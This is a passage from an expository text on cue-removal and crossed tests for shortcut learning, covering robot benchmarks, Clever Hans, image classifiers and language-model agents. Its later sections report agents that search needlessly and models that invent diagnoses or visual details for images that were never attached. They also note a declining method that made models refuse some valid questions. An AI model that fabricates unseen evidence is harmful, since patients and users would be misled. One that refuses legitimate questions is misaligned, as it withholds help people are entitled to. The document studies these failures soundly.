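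*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects and changed the tasks in the LIBERO robot benchmark. Three models that had scored above 90 per cent on the standard version scored far lower after these changes. With objects moved in one suite, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was just "xxx".

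A moved object may simply be hard to reach, so robot tests also need to control for difficulty. *RageVLA* (2026) counts an episode as impossible for any model if the object starts more than 0.855 metres from the robot's base. Ide and colleagues used another model as the reference, where the Atari study used people. They moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the positions where the reference model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8 per cent in the standard positions to 22.1 per cent in these. π0.5's fell only from 98.2 to 89.5 per cent, so unreachable objects can't explain X-VLA's failures.

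The result for π0.5 depended on how often it observed the scene, a setting that is separate from what it learned. These models plan several movements at a time and carry them out before observing again. The figures above are for ten movements between observations. With the default of 50, the same network succeeded in only 40.2 per cent of the moved positions. Most of the failures disappeared with more frequent observations, so an engineer who tested only the default setting might have wrongly concluded that the model had memorised positions.

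In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues varied seven features of the tasks separately. The next table gives success rates for two models they tested and for MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026). The first two models scored 97.1 and 94.2 per cent on the unchanged tasks.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | π0, 2025 | MCF-Proto, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 69.7% |
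| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 66.0% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 82.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 98.3% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 84.0% |

The layout category includes both extra objects and moved targets, so its scores don't show their separate effects. For several models, extra objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it sharply. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall averages of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 and 83.9 per cent for VLANeXt. However, VLANeXt's developers had chosen its design to raise this score, so that figure may overstate how well the model copes with other changes.

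### When the instruction makes no difference

OpenVLA-OFT still had an 81.5 per cent success rate with reworded instructions, largely because the model was not using the instructions. Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, and its success rate hardly changed in the suite where the robot picks up a named object. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

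A test can also go wrong by changing the instructions unintentionally. Ide and colleagues report that LIBERO-Plus added technical settings to 84.7 per cent of its instructions, so that a request to pick up the soup ended with words and numbers describing the camera view. Removing this text raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA by 18 to 52 percentage points, depending on the suite, but changed those of eight other models by at most 8.2 points. SmolVLA's original scores on new camera positions therefore partly reflected its sensitivity to stray text.

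Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, separate changes that leave the correct movement the same, such as a rewording, from changes that require a different movement, such as swapping two objects. A robot that repeats movements from its training can pass any number of tests of the first kind. After correcting how LIBERO-PRO delivered its instructions, Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 9 to 47 per cent of episodes with swapped objects, depending on the suite. GR00T-N1.7, another recent model, succeeded in at most 2 per cent. But a model in *RageVLA* scored 94 per cent on one suite of swapped positions.

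Chen and colleagues also classified what π0.5 did in 381 runs under changed conditions. In 69 per cent, it carried out the original task, another task from its training, or a mixture of them. In 27 per cent, it did what the new situation required, or came close. In the remaining 4 per cent, it moved without any coherent pattern. In most of its failures, then, the model competently did the wrong thing, which resembled goal misgeneralisation more than capability failure.

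The robot used its cameras to guide its reach but not to choose the right object. In nine runs, the researchers swapped the target with another object and then shifted the objects slightly. Each time, the robot reached for the object near the target's old place instead of the one named in the instruction. It adjusted its reach to that object's shifted position, so it was not just replaying fixed coordinates.

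### Counting shortcuts separately from successes

Labelling hundreds of runs by hand takes time and judgement. Gerigk and colleagues' crossed test avoids much of this because it involves only two tasks. The table gives results for their simulated bowl tasks, where the cue was the camera's viewpoint, and for a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. The real robot's cue was the cup's colour, sometimes together with a blue towel in the background. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older image and language component.

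| Model and cue | Success with training pairs | Success with crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, viewpoint | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, viewpoint | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, viewpoint | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, cup colour | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, cup colour and towel | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour and towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

π0 and SmolVLA had similarly low success rates in the crossed viewpoint test, but they failed in different ways. π0 nearly always reached for the wrong bowl, while SmolVLA never did and usually just failed to complete the task. π0 therefore needs training that breaks the link between viewpoint and task, whereas SmolVLA probably needs more practice with each task from other viewpoints. SmolVLA did sometimes follow shortcuts in the real-robot test, where it followed the cue in more than a quarter of crossed trials when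 cup colour and background both pointed to the wrong side.

Gerigk and colleagues also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network is trained to predict the task from the model's processed images, while the model's visual part is trained to make that prediction harder. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the image. In the crossed viewpoint test, π0's success rate rose to 48 per cent and its shortcut rate fell to zero. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the model still followed the cue about 90 per cent of the time. The real-robot results come from only one trained copy of each model per condition. No experiment included more than two paired tasks, and with more tasks a robot could fail by carrying out any of several wrong ones.

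### What varied levels can and cannot test

A program that generates thousands of levels or rooms can test whether a system has memorised particular layouts and whether it can cope with new backgrounds and obstacles. But as CoinRun showed, even 100,000 levels can't separate a cue from the goal if the program always places them together.

Even moving the goal may not expose every shortcut. Suppose the delivery robot's generator combines ten wallpapers, ten floors and ten furniture arrangements, and puts the parcel and the lamp together in any of four corners, giving 4,000 different rooms. The route-repeater fails in most of them because the parcel is no longer always in the same corner, but the lamp-seeker succeeds in all of them. If the generator instead chooses the two corners independently, there are 16 pairs of positions, and the lamp and parcel are apart in 12. The lamp-seeker's success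 rate then falls to about 25 per cent, apart from accidental successes. The test therefore depends on which features vary independently, and an engineer can check this by listing everything the generator places and looking for pairs that always move together.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on a real robot arm. They trained one model on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, where the same instruction required different movements. With objects in new positions, the first model succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. A third model, which had the same varied demonstrations but trained on matching scenes together, succeeded in 35. In simulation, even after the researchers quadrupled the number of standard demonstrations, success on tasks that required a new movement stayed at least 34 percentage points below success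 on familiar tasks.

The robot must also be able to see the variation. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent, apparently because the model could not tell which of two movements was correct. Mirroring the scenes from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, made the difference visible and restored normal performance.

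## Experiments that remove a cue, and how they differ from forcing a choice between cues

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced these abilities to the people asking the questions. He began with tests where nobody present knew the answer. To test reading, for example, he showed the horse number cards that no one else could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 such tests, compared with 98 per cent of 42 tests where the questioner knew the number.

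A *cue removal test* deletes or weakens a cue, leaves the rest alone and measures the change in behaviour. Pfungst did this with the horse Hans by using a questioner who did not know the answer. Hans still saw the card and heard the question, but the questioner could no longer give the answer away. Pfungst did not need to know what the signal was, because this removed every signal that depended on the questioner knowing the answer.

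To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner stood out of sight, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans answered correctly in 6 per cent of the tests when he could not see the questioner and in 89 per cent when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain his failures.

Smaller blinders had earlier given confusing results. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72 per cent of those correctly. The horse's owner, von Osten, counted such doubtful tests as tests without sight. By that count, Hans answered about 53 per cent correctly without seeing anyone, which makes sight look much less important than it was.

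Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and unintentionally jerked their heads up when Hans reached the right number. He then set this signal against the correct answer by asking Hans to add 3 and 4 but staying bent forward until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14. This was a crossed test, or a *forced choice* between cues, because Hans could not follow both the sum and the questioner's posture.

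Removing a cue and forcing a choice between cues supported the same explanation for Hans, but in image recognition the two methods have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network.

### Texture against shape

The dispute is about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar.

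The researchers therefore switched to a forced choice, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The network VGG-16 chose the texture 82.8 per cent of the time, and three other networks chose it between 57 and 78 per cent of the time.

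The preference depended heavily on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained one of the designs, ResNet-50, on a version of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaced each picture's texture. The network's share of shape choices rose from 22 to 81 per cent.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the procedure:

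1. The textures also carried colours and pieces of outline from the pictures they came from. Some of the "textures" of man-made objects were in fact pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.
2. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did.
3. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

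An earlier experiment supports the second objection. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the backgrounds of the same images white and showed them to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Its shape choices rose from 21.4 to 66.3 per cent without retraining. The white background also made the outlines stand out more, so 66.3 per cent is not a neutral measure either. In simpler artificial pictures, the networks tended to prefer whichever feature covered more pixels, whether colour, shape or texture.

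Some people in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they couldn't make out the texture in the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the shape or the texture in these images. People's agreement with one another was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

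Kim and colleagues also criticise the score, which is the ratio of shape choices to all choices that match either cue. A network that recognises the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80 and 20 per cent. Using new images and a new score, they put ResNet-50's texture preference at 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But each new image shows only a shape or only a texture, so the new score compares how well the network recognises each cue separately. The network could still favour texture when the two conflict.

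### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues returned to removing cues, weakening one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. Using a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the outlines of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserved most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

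Twenty people and 12 networks classified the pictures. The table shows some of the results as a percentage of each person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
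| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without much texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. The scoring rule somewhat exaggerated the drop, because it counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50 per cent. Counting the network's top answer regardless of its probability raises the 28 per cent to 36.

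More seriously, shuffling may have destroyed more information than smoothing did. By the researchers' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape information, while smoothing left 52 per cent of the texture information. These percentages are not directly comparable because the measures use different scales. But if shuffling did destroy more information, a network that used both features equally could lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing.

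Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to compare the two edits at equal levels of damage. They estimate the damage as follows:

1. Take a fixed set of simple measurements of each original photograph, such as how strongly brightness varies at different scales.
2. Find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
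3. Calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A higher J means that the categories are easier to tell apart.
4. Edit the photographs and calculate J again, using the same combinations.
5. Calculate the damage as 1 − (J after editing ÷ J before editing).

For example, if blurring lowers J from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then look for a shape distortion that also causes damage of 0.25, and compare how much accuracy a network keeps under each edit.

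When the edits did similar damage, all five CNNs that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy from weakened texture than from weakened shape. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking, but matching the damage may not be the main reason. Jiang and colleagues also used different edits, with an ordinary blur instead of the edge-preserving filter and smooth warping instead of shuffled squares. In a preliminary comparison that used one strength of each edit and did not match the damage, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72 per cent under warping.

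Blur also softens outlines, so some of the loss Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from shape. Their damage scale depends on the measurements they chose, which may miss information the networks use. They therefore limit their conclusion to the edits, networks and images they tested. Together, the experiments show that ordinary CNNs use both texture and shape, but not which matters more.

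### When the two kinds of test disagree

A forced-choice experiment shows which cue the system follows when two cues conflict, while a removal experiment shows how much the system's performance depends on one cue. The results can differ even if both experiments are done perfectly.

Suppose a network sorts 100 photographs into cats and elephants by adding up points. The animal's outline always gives 2 points to the right answer. Its skin or fur gives 3 points, but only in the 40 close-up photographs. In the other 60, the animal is too far away for its texture to show. The network picks the animal with more points and guesses if neither has any.

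| Test | 40 close photographs | 60 distant photographs | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 5 points for the right animal | 2 points for the right animal | 100% correct |
| Texture removed | 2 points for the right animal | 2 points for the right animal | 100% correct |
| Outline removed | 3 points for the right animal | No points, so 30 lucky guesses | 70% correct |
| Clear texture of the other animal added | 2 points for outline, 3 for texture | 2 points for outline, 3 for texture | Texture chosen 100% of the time |

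The network follows texture in every conflict picture. On ordinary photographs, however, removing texture does not reduce its accuracy, while removing the outline reduces it by 30 percentage points. The results differ because every conflict picture contains a clear texture, which most of the ordinary photographs lack. Geirhos and colleagues similarly used only texture pictures that all four of their networks had recognised.

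The right test depends on what the system will encounter in use. If the delivery robot is going to a building without red lamps, the engineer should test it with the lamp removed. If the building has red lamps in other places, she should put the lamp and the parcel in different places so that the robot has to choose between them. A robot that drives to any lit lamp, and looks for the parcel only when it sees no lit lamp, would pass the first test and fail the second.

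Neither test shows by itself that the network has a fault, because relying on a cue is a problem only if the cue and the intended goal can lead to different answers. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing reduced accuracy much more in networks trained on satellite and aerial images than in networks trained on ordinary photographs, but texture is a reasonable cue for recognising farmland or housing.

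### What else a removal can change

Removing a cue can make the input unfamiliar. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them, for instance, creates false edges where the squares meet. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied them onto pictures whose squares were still in place. With an 8-by-8 grid, the ordinary ResNet50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7 per cent with shuffled squares, so the false edges could account for about half of the accuracy it lost to shuffling. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 91 and 35 per cent, so the edges could account for only about a seventh of its lost accuracy.

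These shares are approximate, because the added edges also interrupted the outlines a little. But the false edges probably caused some of the drop to 28 per cent in the main experiment, which used a 6-by-6 grid. The false edges may also exaggerate the benefit of modern training, which often includes pictures with patches erased or replaced. Pictures with shuffled squares would differ less from that training data.

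Pfungst avoided this problem by keeping the blinders on when the questioner stepped into view. Likewise, the researchers who altered Pong froze the opponent's paddle instead of deleting it.

Sometimes removing the cue makes the input more ordinary. Wolff and Wolff reproduced an experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues in which each training picture of a handwritten digit had one extra pixel, whose position identified the digit. When Jacobsen and colleagues removed the pixel from the test pictures, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 13 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. The test pictures were then normal digits, so damage to the image can't explain the failure.

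Another cue may also stand in for the one the tester removed. In the example with cats and elephants, the outline hid the loss of texture. Pfungst met the same difficulty when he asked Hans which day of the week various dates fell on. Hans got 4 of 14 right, but the horse's keeper was present and knew those four answers. Hans failed on dates further away, which the keeper could not easily work out.

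Burgert and colleagues saw signs that networks trained only on small collections of photographs use other cues when one is removed. These networks did worse than networks first trained on ImageNet when the pictures were lightly shuffled, but better in several cases, most clearly on flowers, when the pictures were heavily shuffled. The researchers suggest that the networks trained only on small collections turned to colour and texture once little shape was left. Testers who delete a hint from a language model's prompt, or withhold the picture a question refers to, also have to consider what else the model could use to find the answer.

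Removing one cue at a time can make each of two cues look unimportant if either is enough, or essential if the network needs both. Wolff and Wolff found an example of the second case when they trained networks on handwritten digits that varied less than usual. At intermediate levels of variety, the networks did well with the digit and an extra pixel together but could not reliably use either alone. One remedy is to remove cues in combination as well as separately. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two features at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

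Removing a cue can also remove other information or leave some of the cue in place. Blurring an image weakens outlines as well as texture, and shuffling its squares can mix parts of the object with the background. Clever Hans, the horse, could still see the questioner when he wore small blinders. A tester therefore needs to measure what the edit changed before interpreting the change in behaviour.

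### Whether the right feature was ever learned

A network that fails without a cue may never have learned the right feature, or it may have learned the feature and given it too little weight. To tell these apart, researchers can retrain only the network's last layer. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds them up with different weights to choose a label.

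Waterbirds, a common test set, shows why the weights matter. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training most birds appear against a matching background of water or land. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. If retraining lowers the background feature's weight to 0, the score becomes +1 and the network classifies the bird correctly, using a feature it had before retraining.

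Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They retrained the last layer on separate data with equal numbers from each combination of label and cue, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. This was enough to make the networks much less dependent on the cue, so the earlier layers must have contained usable information about the intended feature.

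Researchers usually measure success by *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the system does worst. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, report that a last layer retrained on the original training images reached 79.4 per cent on Waterbirds, while one retrained on images from the new conditions reached 93.9 per cent. Both used the same features, so the difference came from the data used to weight them.

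Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method sometimes seemed to work even with data as unbalanced as the training set. They found that retraining helped mainly when the new data had a better balance of groups than the old, and brought no improvement when the balance was the same. Some earlier methods appeared to work without balanced groups because they balanced the classes, or gave extra weight to examples that the network got wrong, which indirectly evened out the groups. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that training bunches the features of each class together and so distorts the last layer.

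Uselis and Oh still saw some improvement after retraining the last layer on the original, unbalanced images. This may be because they chose their training settings using a separate set of images taken from the new conditions, which would have favoured settings that worked under those conditions.

If retraining the last layer fails, earlier layers may still contain the information. Uselis and Oh attached new classifiers to the intermediate layers and left the rest of the network unchanged. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the cue because few of the men in the training images were blond. With classifiers trained only on the original images, worst-group accuracy was 82.0 per cent at the best intermediate layer and 56.0 per cent at the last layer. They again used images from the new conditions to choose the layer.

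The best layer differed between tasks, and the benefit depended on the network's design. In tests with plenty of data from the new conditions, using intermediate layers improved the accuracy of one type of CNN by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points, while the change for vision transformers ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points. The researchers think later layers may become too specialised to the training data. The maze-solving mouse fits this pattern, because it often ignored cheese that its network had registered.

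Failing a removal or crossed test therefore doesn't prove that a network never learned the right feature. But successful retraining doesn't prove that the original network used that feature, because the new classifier learned its own weights from labelled examples. It also doesn't show when the network learned the feature. Hill and colleagues' image networks had trained on ImageNet before they saw the birds or the celebrities, so they may have learned the right features then. Repeating the retraining on the networks as they were before the final task would help determine whether they had.

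The result still helps an engineer choose a repair. If a new last layer works, she needs only a small set of balanced examples and little computing power. If it fails but an earlier layer works, she can build the classifier on that layer. If no layer works, the information may be missing or in a form that a simple classifier can't use, and she will probably have to retrain more of the network on examples where the cue and the goal lead to different answers.

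## Cue tests on language models and tool-using agents

The image networks in the retraining experiments had learned from labelled photographs, so researchers could count how often a water background accompanied a waterbird. Nobody can make such a count for a large language model, because even its developers know only part of the text it learned from. The cues also have meanings of their own. The word "source" before a question suggests looking something up to anyone who reads English, whereas only training links a red lamp with parcels. And a shortcut may still lead to a correct final answer, so a tester who marks only answers will miss it.

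*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an early case from DeepMind. Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and gave the correct answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but every sample answer came after a question, and Gopher seems to have followed the samples.

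### Needless web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching usually helps, and 500 mathematical questions from the DeepMath collection, where running a Python program is more useful. They added a tag to every factual question but to none of the mathematical ones. The reward depended only on the final answer.

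One tag named a web index as the question's source, another was the word "reference", and a third told the agent to put its final answer between markers. The researchers trained a separate agent for each. They then gave each agent mathematical questions in two versions, one with the tag and one without. Since training never paired the tag with mathematics, the tagged version is a crossed test, and the untagged version shows what the agent does without the cue. The measure is the difference in tool-call rate:

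difference = share of tagged questions on which the agent calls the tool − share of the same questions without the tag on which it calls the tool

The next table gives the results for DeepMath and for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the agents had not trained on.

| Tag and test | Searches with tag | Searches without | Difference | Accuracy with tag | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
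| Web index, GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web index, DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Reference, GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference, DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer format, GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Answer format, DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 48.8% | 57.4% |

With the web-index tag, the agent searched the web on 40 per cent of the school problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the tag. Accuracy fell much further with the answer-format tag. On GSM8K it dropped by 11.8 points while searches rose by 9.5, so needless searching probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

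The tags had almost no effect on the model before training, or on an agent trained on the same questions without tags. The difference in searches was at most 1.8 points in either case. The agents had therefore learned the habit from the tagged training questions.

Yang and colleagues also reversed the arrangement. They attached tags that suggested programming to the mathematical questions and looked for needless Python calls on factual ones. The tags were an imitation of a cell heading from a programming notebook, the word "code", and the line that often opens a Python script. The notebook tag had no effect, and the word "code" added at most 3.8 points. The script line added as much as 5.2 points, but it had nearly the same effect on an agent trained without tags.

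### Does competence come before the shortcut?

Yang and colleagues' explanation for the contrast is that an agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

The programming tags might have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the two sets. When they attached the search tags to the mathematical questions, Python calls on factual questions rose by at most 2.2 points. When they attached the programming tags to the factual questions, searches on mathematical questions rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. Skill with a tool was therefore not enough, and the tag also had to suggest that tool. The answer-format instruction fits this explanation poorly. Yang and colleagues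 class it as a search tag because such instructions are common in systems that retrieve documents, but its wording has nothing to do with searching.

The researchers trained only one agent per condition, so the individual figures could change with another seed. The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance. Among the 12 combinations of tag and question type, the effect appeared only in the three that paired a search tag with factual questions. If three of the 12 agents had shown the effect at random, the chance of it being those three would have been 1 in 220.

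That pattern doesn't establish that competence comes first. The factual and mathematical questions differed in subject, difficulty and tool, and no experiment varied competence alone. The model was also already good at mathematics, solving about 90 per cent of the GSM8K problems before training. A narrower explanation is that searching earned extra reward during training and running programs earned little. The rewarded behaviour included searching after seeing a tag, so the skill and the shortcut would develop together. To test these explanations, researchers could save copies of the agent throughout its 30 training steps and give each the tagged mathematical questions. They could also use mathematical questions on which Python clearly helps and check whether the programming tags then take effect.

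Exceptions in the training data weakened the shortcut, but many were needed. When 20 per cent of the questions with the answer-format tag were mathematical, the tag still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 30 per cent the effect disappeared. This threshold is approximate because only one agent was trained at each percentage. In CoinRun, exceptions in only 2 per cent of levels had been enough to weaken the shortcut.

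The researchers removed the effect more directly by changing the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each tool call as necessary or unnecessary. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary call, so two unnecessary searches followed by a correct answer scored zero. Searches fell to 0.3 per cent or less on both mathematical tests, with or without the tag, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. However, an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also have a low search rate on mathematical questions. A fuller test would check that the agent still searches when it can't answer a question without doing so.

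### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cue they had not trained into the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move through a grid drawn in text characters and reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid. An earlier version hid distant squares, and in that version both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1 often backtracked or headed for known dead ends. These errors made it hard to distinguish a wrong goal from poor navigation.

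In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key.

The 75 per cent should be compared with about 50 per cent, because a random wrong move on an open grid takes the agent closer to any given square about half the time. About 97 per cent of all moves were optimal, so few were wasted. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The best comparison would be how often it took the same route with the key removed. Arghal and colleagues instead report that paths with and without the key overlapped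 by 65.6 per cent on average. However, two runs on an identical grid would also differ somewhat.

Some wasted moves may come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. In mazes without keys, the researchers trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. These mistakes are capability failures, but they would not obviously make the agent drift towards a key.

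Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B associates keys with progress because its training text describes games in which keys matter. The agent in Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game learned a similar habit from its own rewards, but GPT-OSS-20B's association could come from anywhere in its training text or from the prompt.

### Questions about images that are not there

With models that take both images and text, testers can remove the evidence the model is meant to use and measure how much of its performance remains. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them without the pictures to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time.

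On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. This range overstates how much the text alone reveals about the answers, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 80 per cent with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5 per cent of its accuracy.

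Better evidence comes from a small language model that can't process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on about 573,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The training and test questions evidently shared patterns in their wording.

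Training does little to discourage a model from relying on the text. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best model that uses the image with the best one that ignores it. The difference in their average training loss is

loss without image − loss with image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 99 per cent likely, and the image always determines the correct answer. The image then adds only 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording made both answers equally likely. When the wording predicts the answer this well, the training loss is nearly the same for a model that uses the image and one that doesn't.

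A missing-image test shows what a model can do with the text alone, but the model may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer given with the image present does not reveal whether it came from the image or the text. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also swapped in wrong images, either of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, or of a very different kind. Ten open models, tested with blank and wrong images, answered as if the image fitted the question in 45 to 88 per cent of cases.

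Training the models to decline such questions lowered this to between 3 and 18 per cent, but the result depended on the choice of training examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with only blank images added to the normal examples, always declined blank images but accepted 92 per cent of wrong ones, more than before training. It had learned to recognise a black picture instead of checking whether the picture fitted the question, and a test with blank images alone would have missed this. The full method also made the model refuse between 3.5 and 25 per cent of valid questions, depending on the seed.

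In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested the newer commercial models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt asked for a diagnosis and referred to an attached image, but no image was attached. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the models declined to give a diagnosis in about 82 per cent of some 11,700 responses and invented one in the rest.

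The models behind that average differed widely. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Claude for six. Gemini did so in no more than 3 per cent of responses for any described patient. Claude's failures were concentrated in one case, a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses for this patient, but always declined when the prompt omitted his description. It also declined all 100 times when Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion". The same substitution for another patient made little difference to GPT-5.4, which gave its usual diagnosis in 62 per cent of responses with "mole" and 65 per cent with "lesion".

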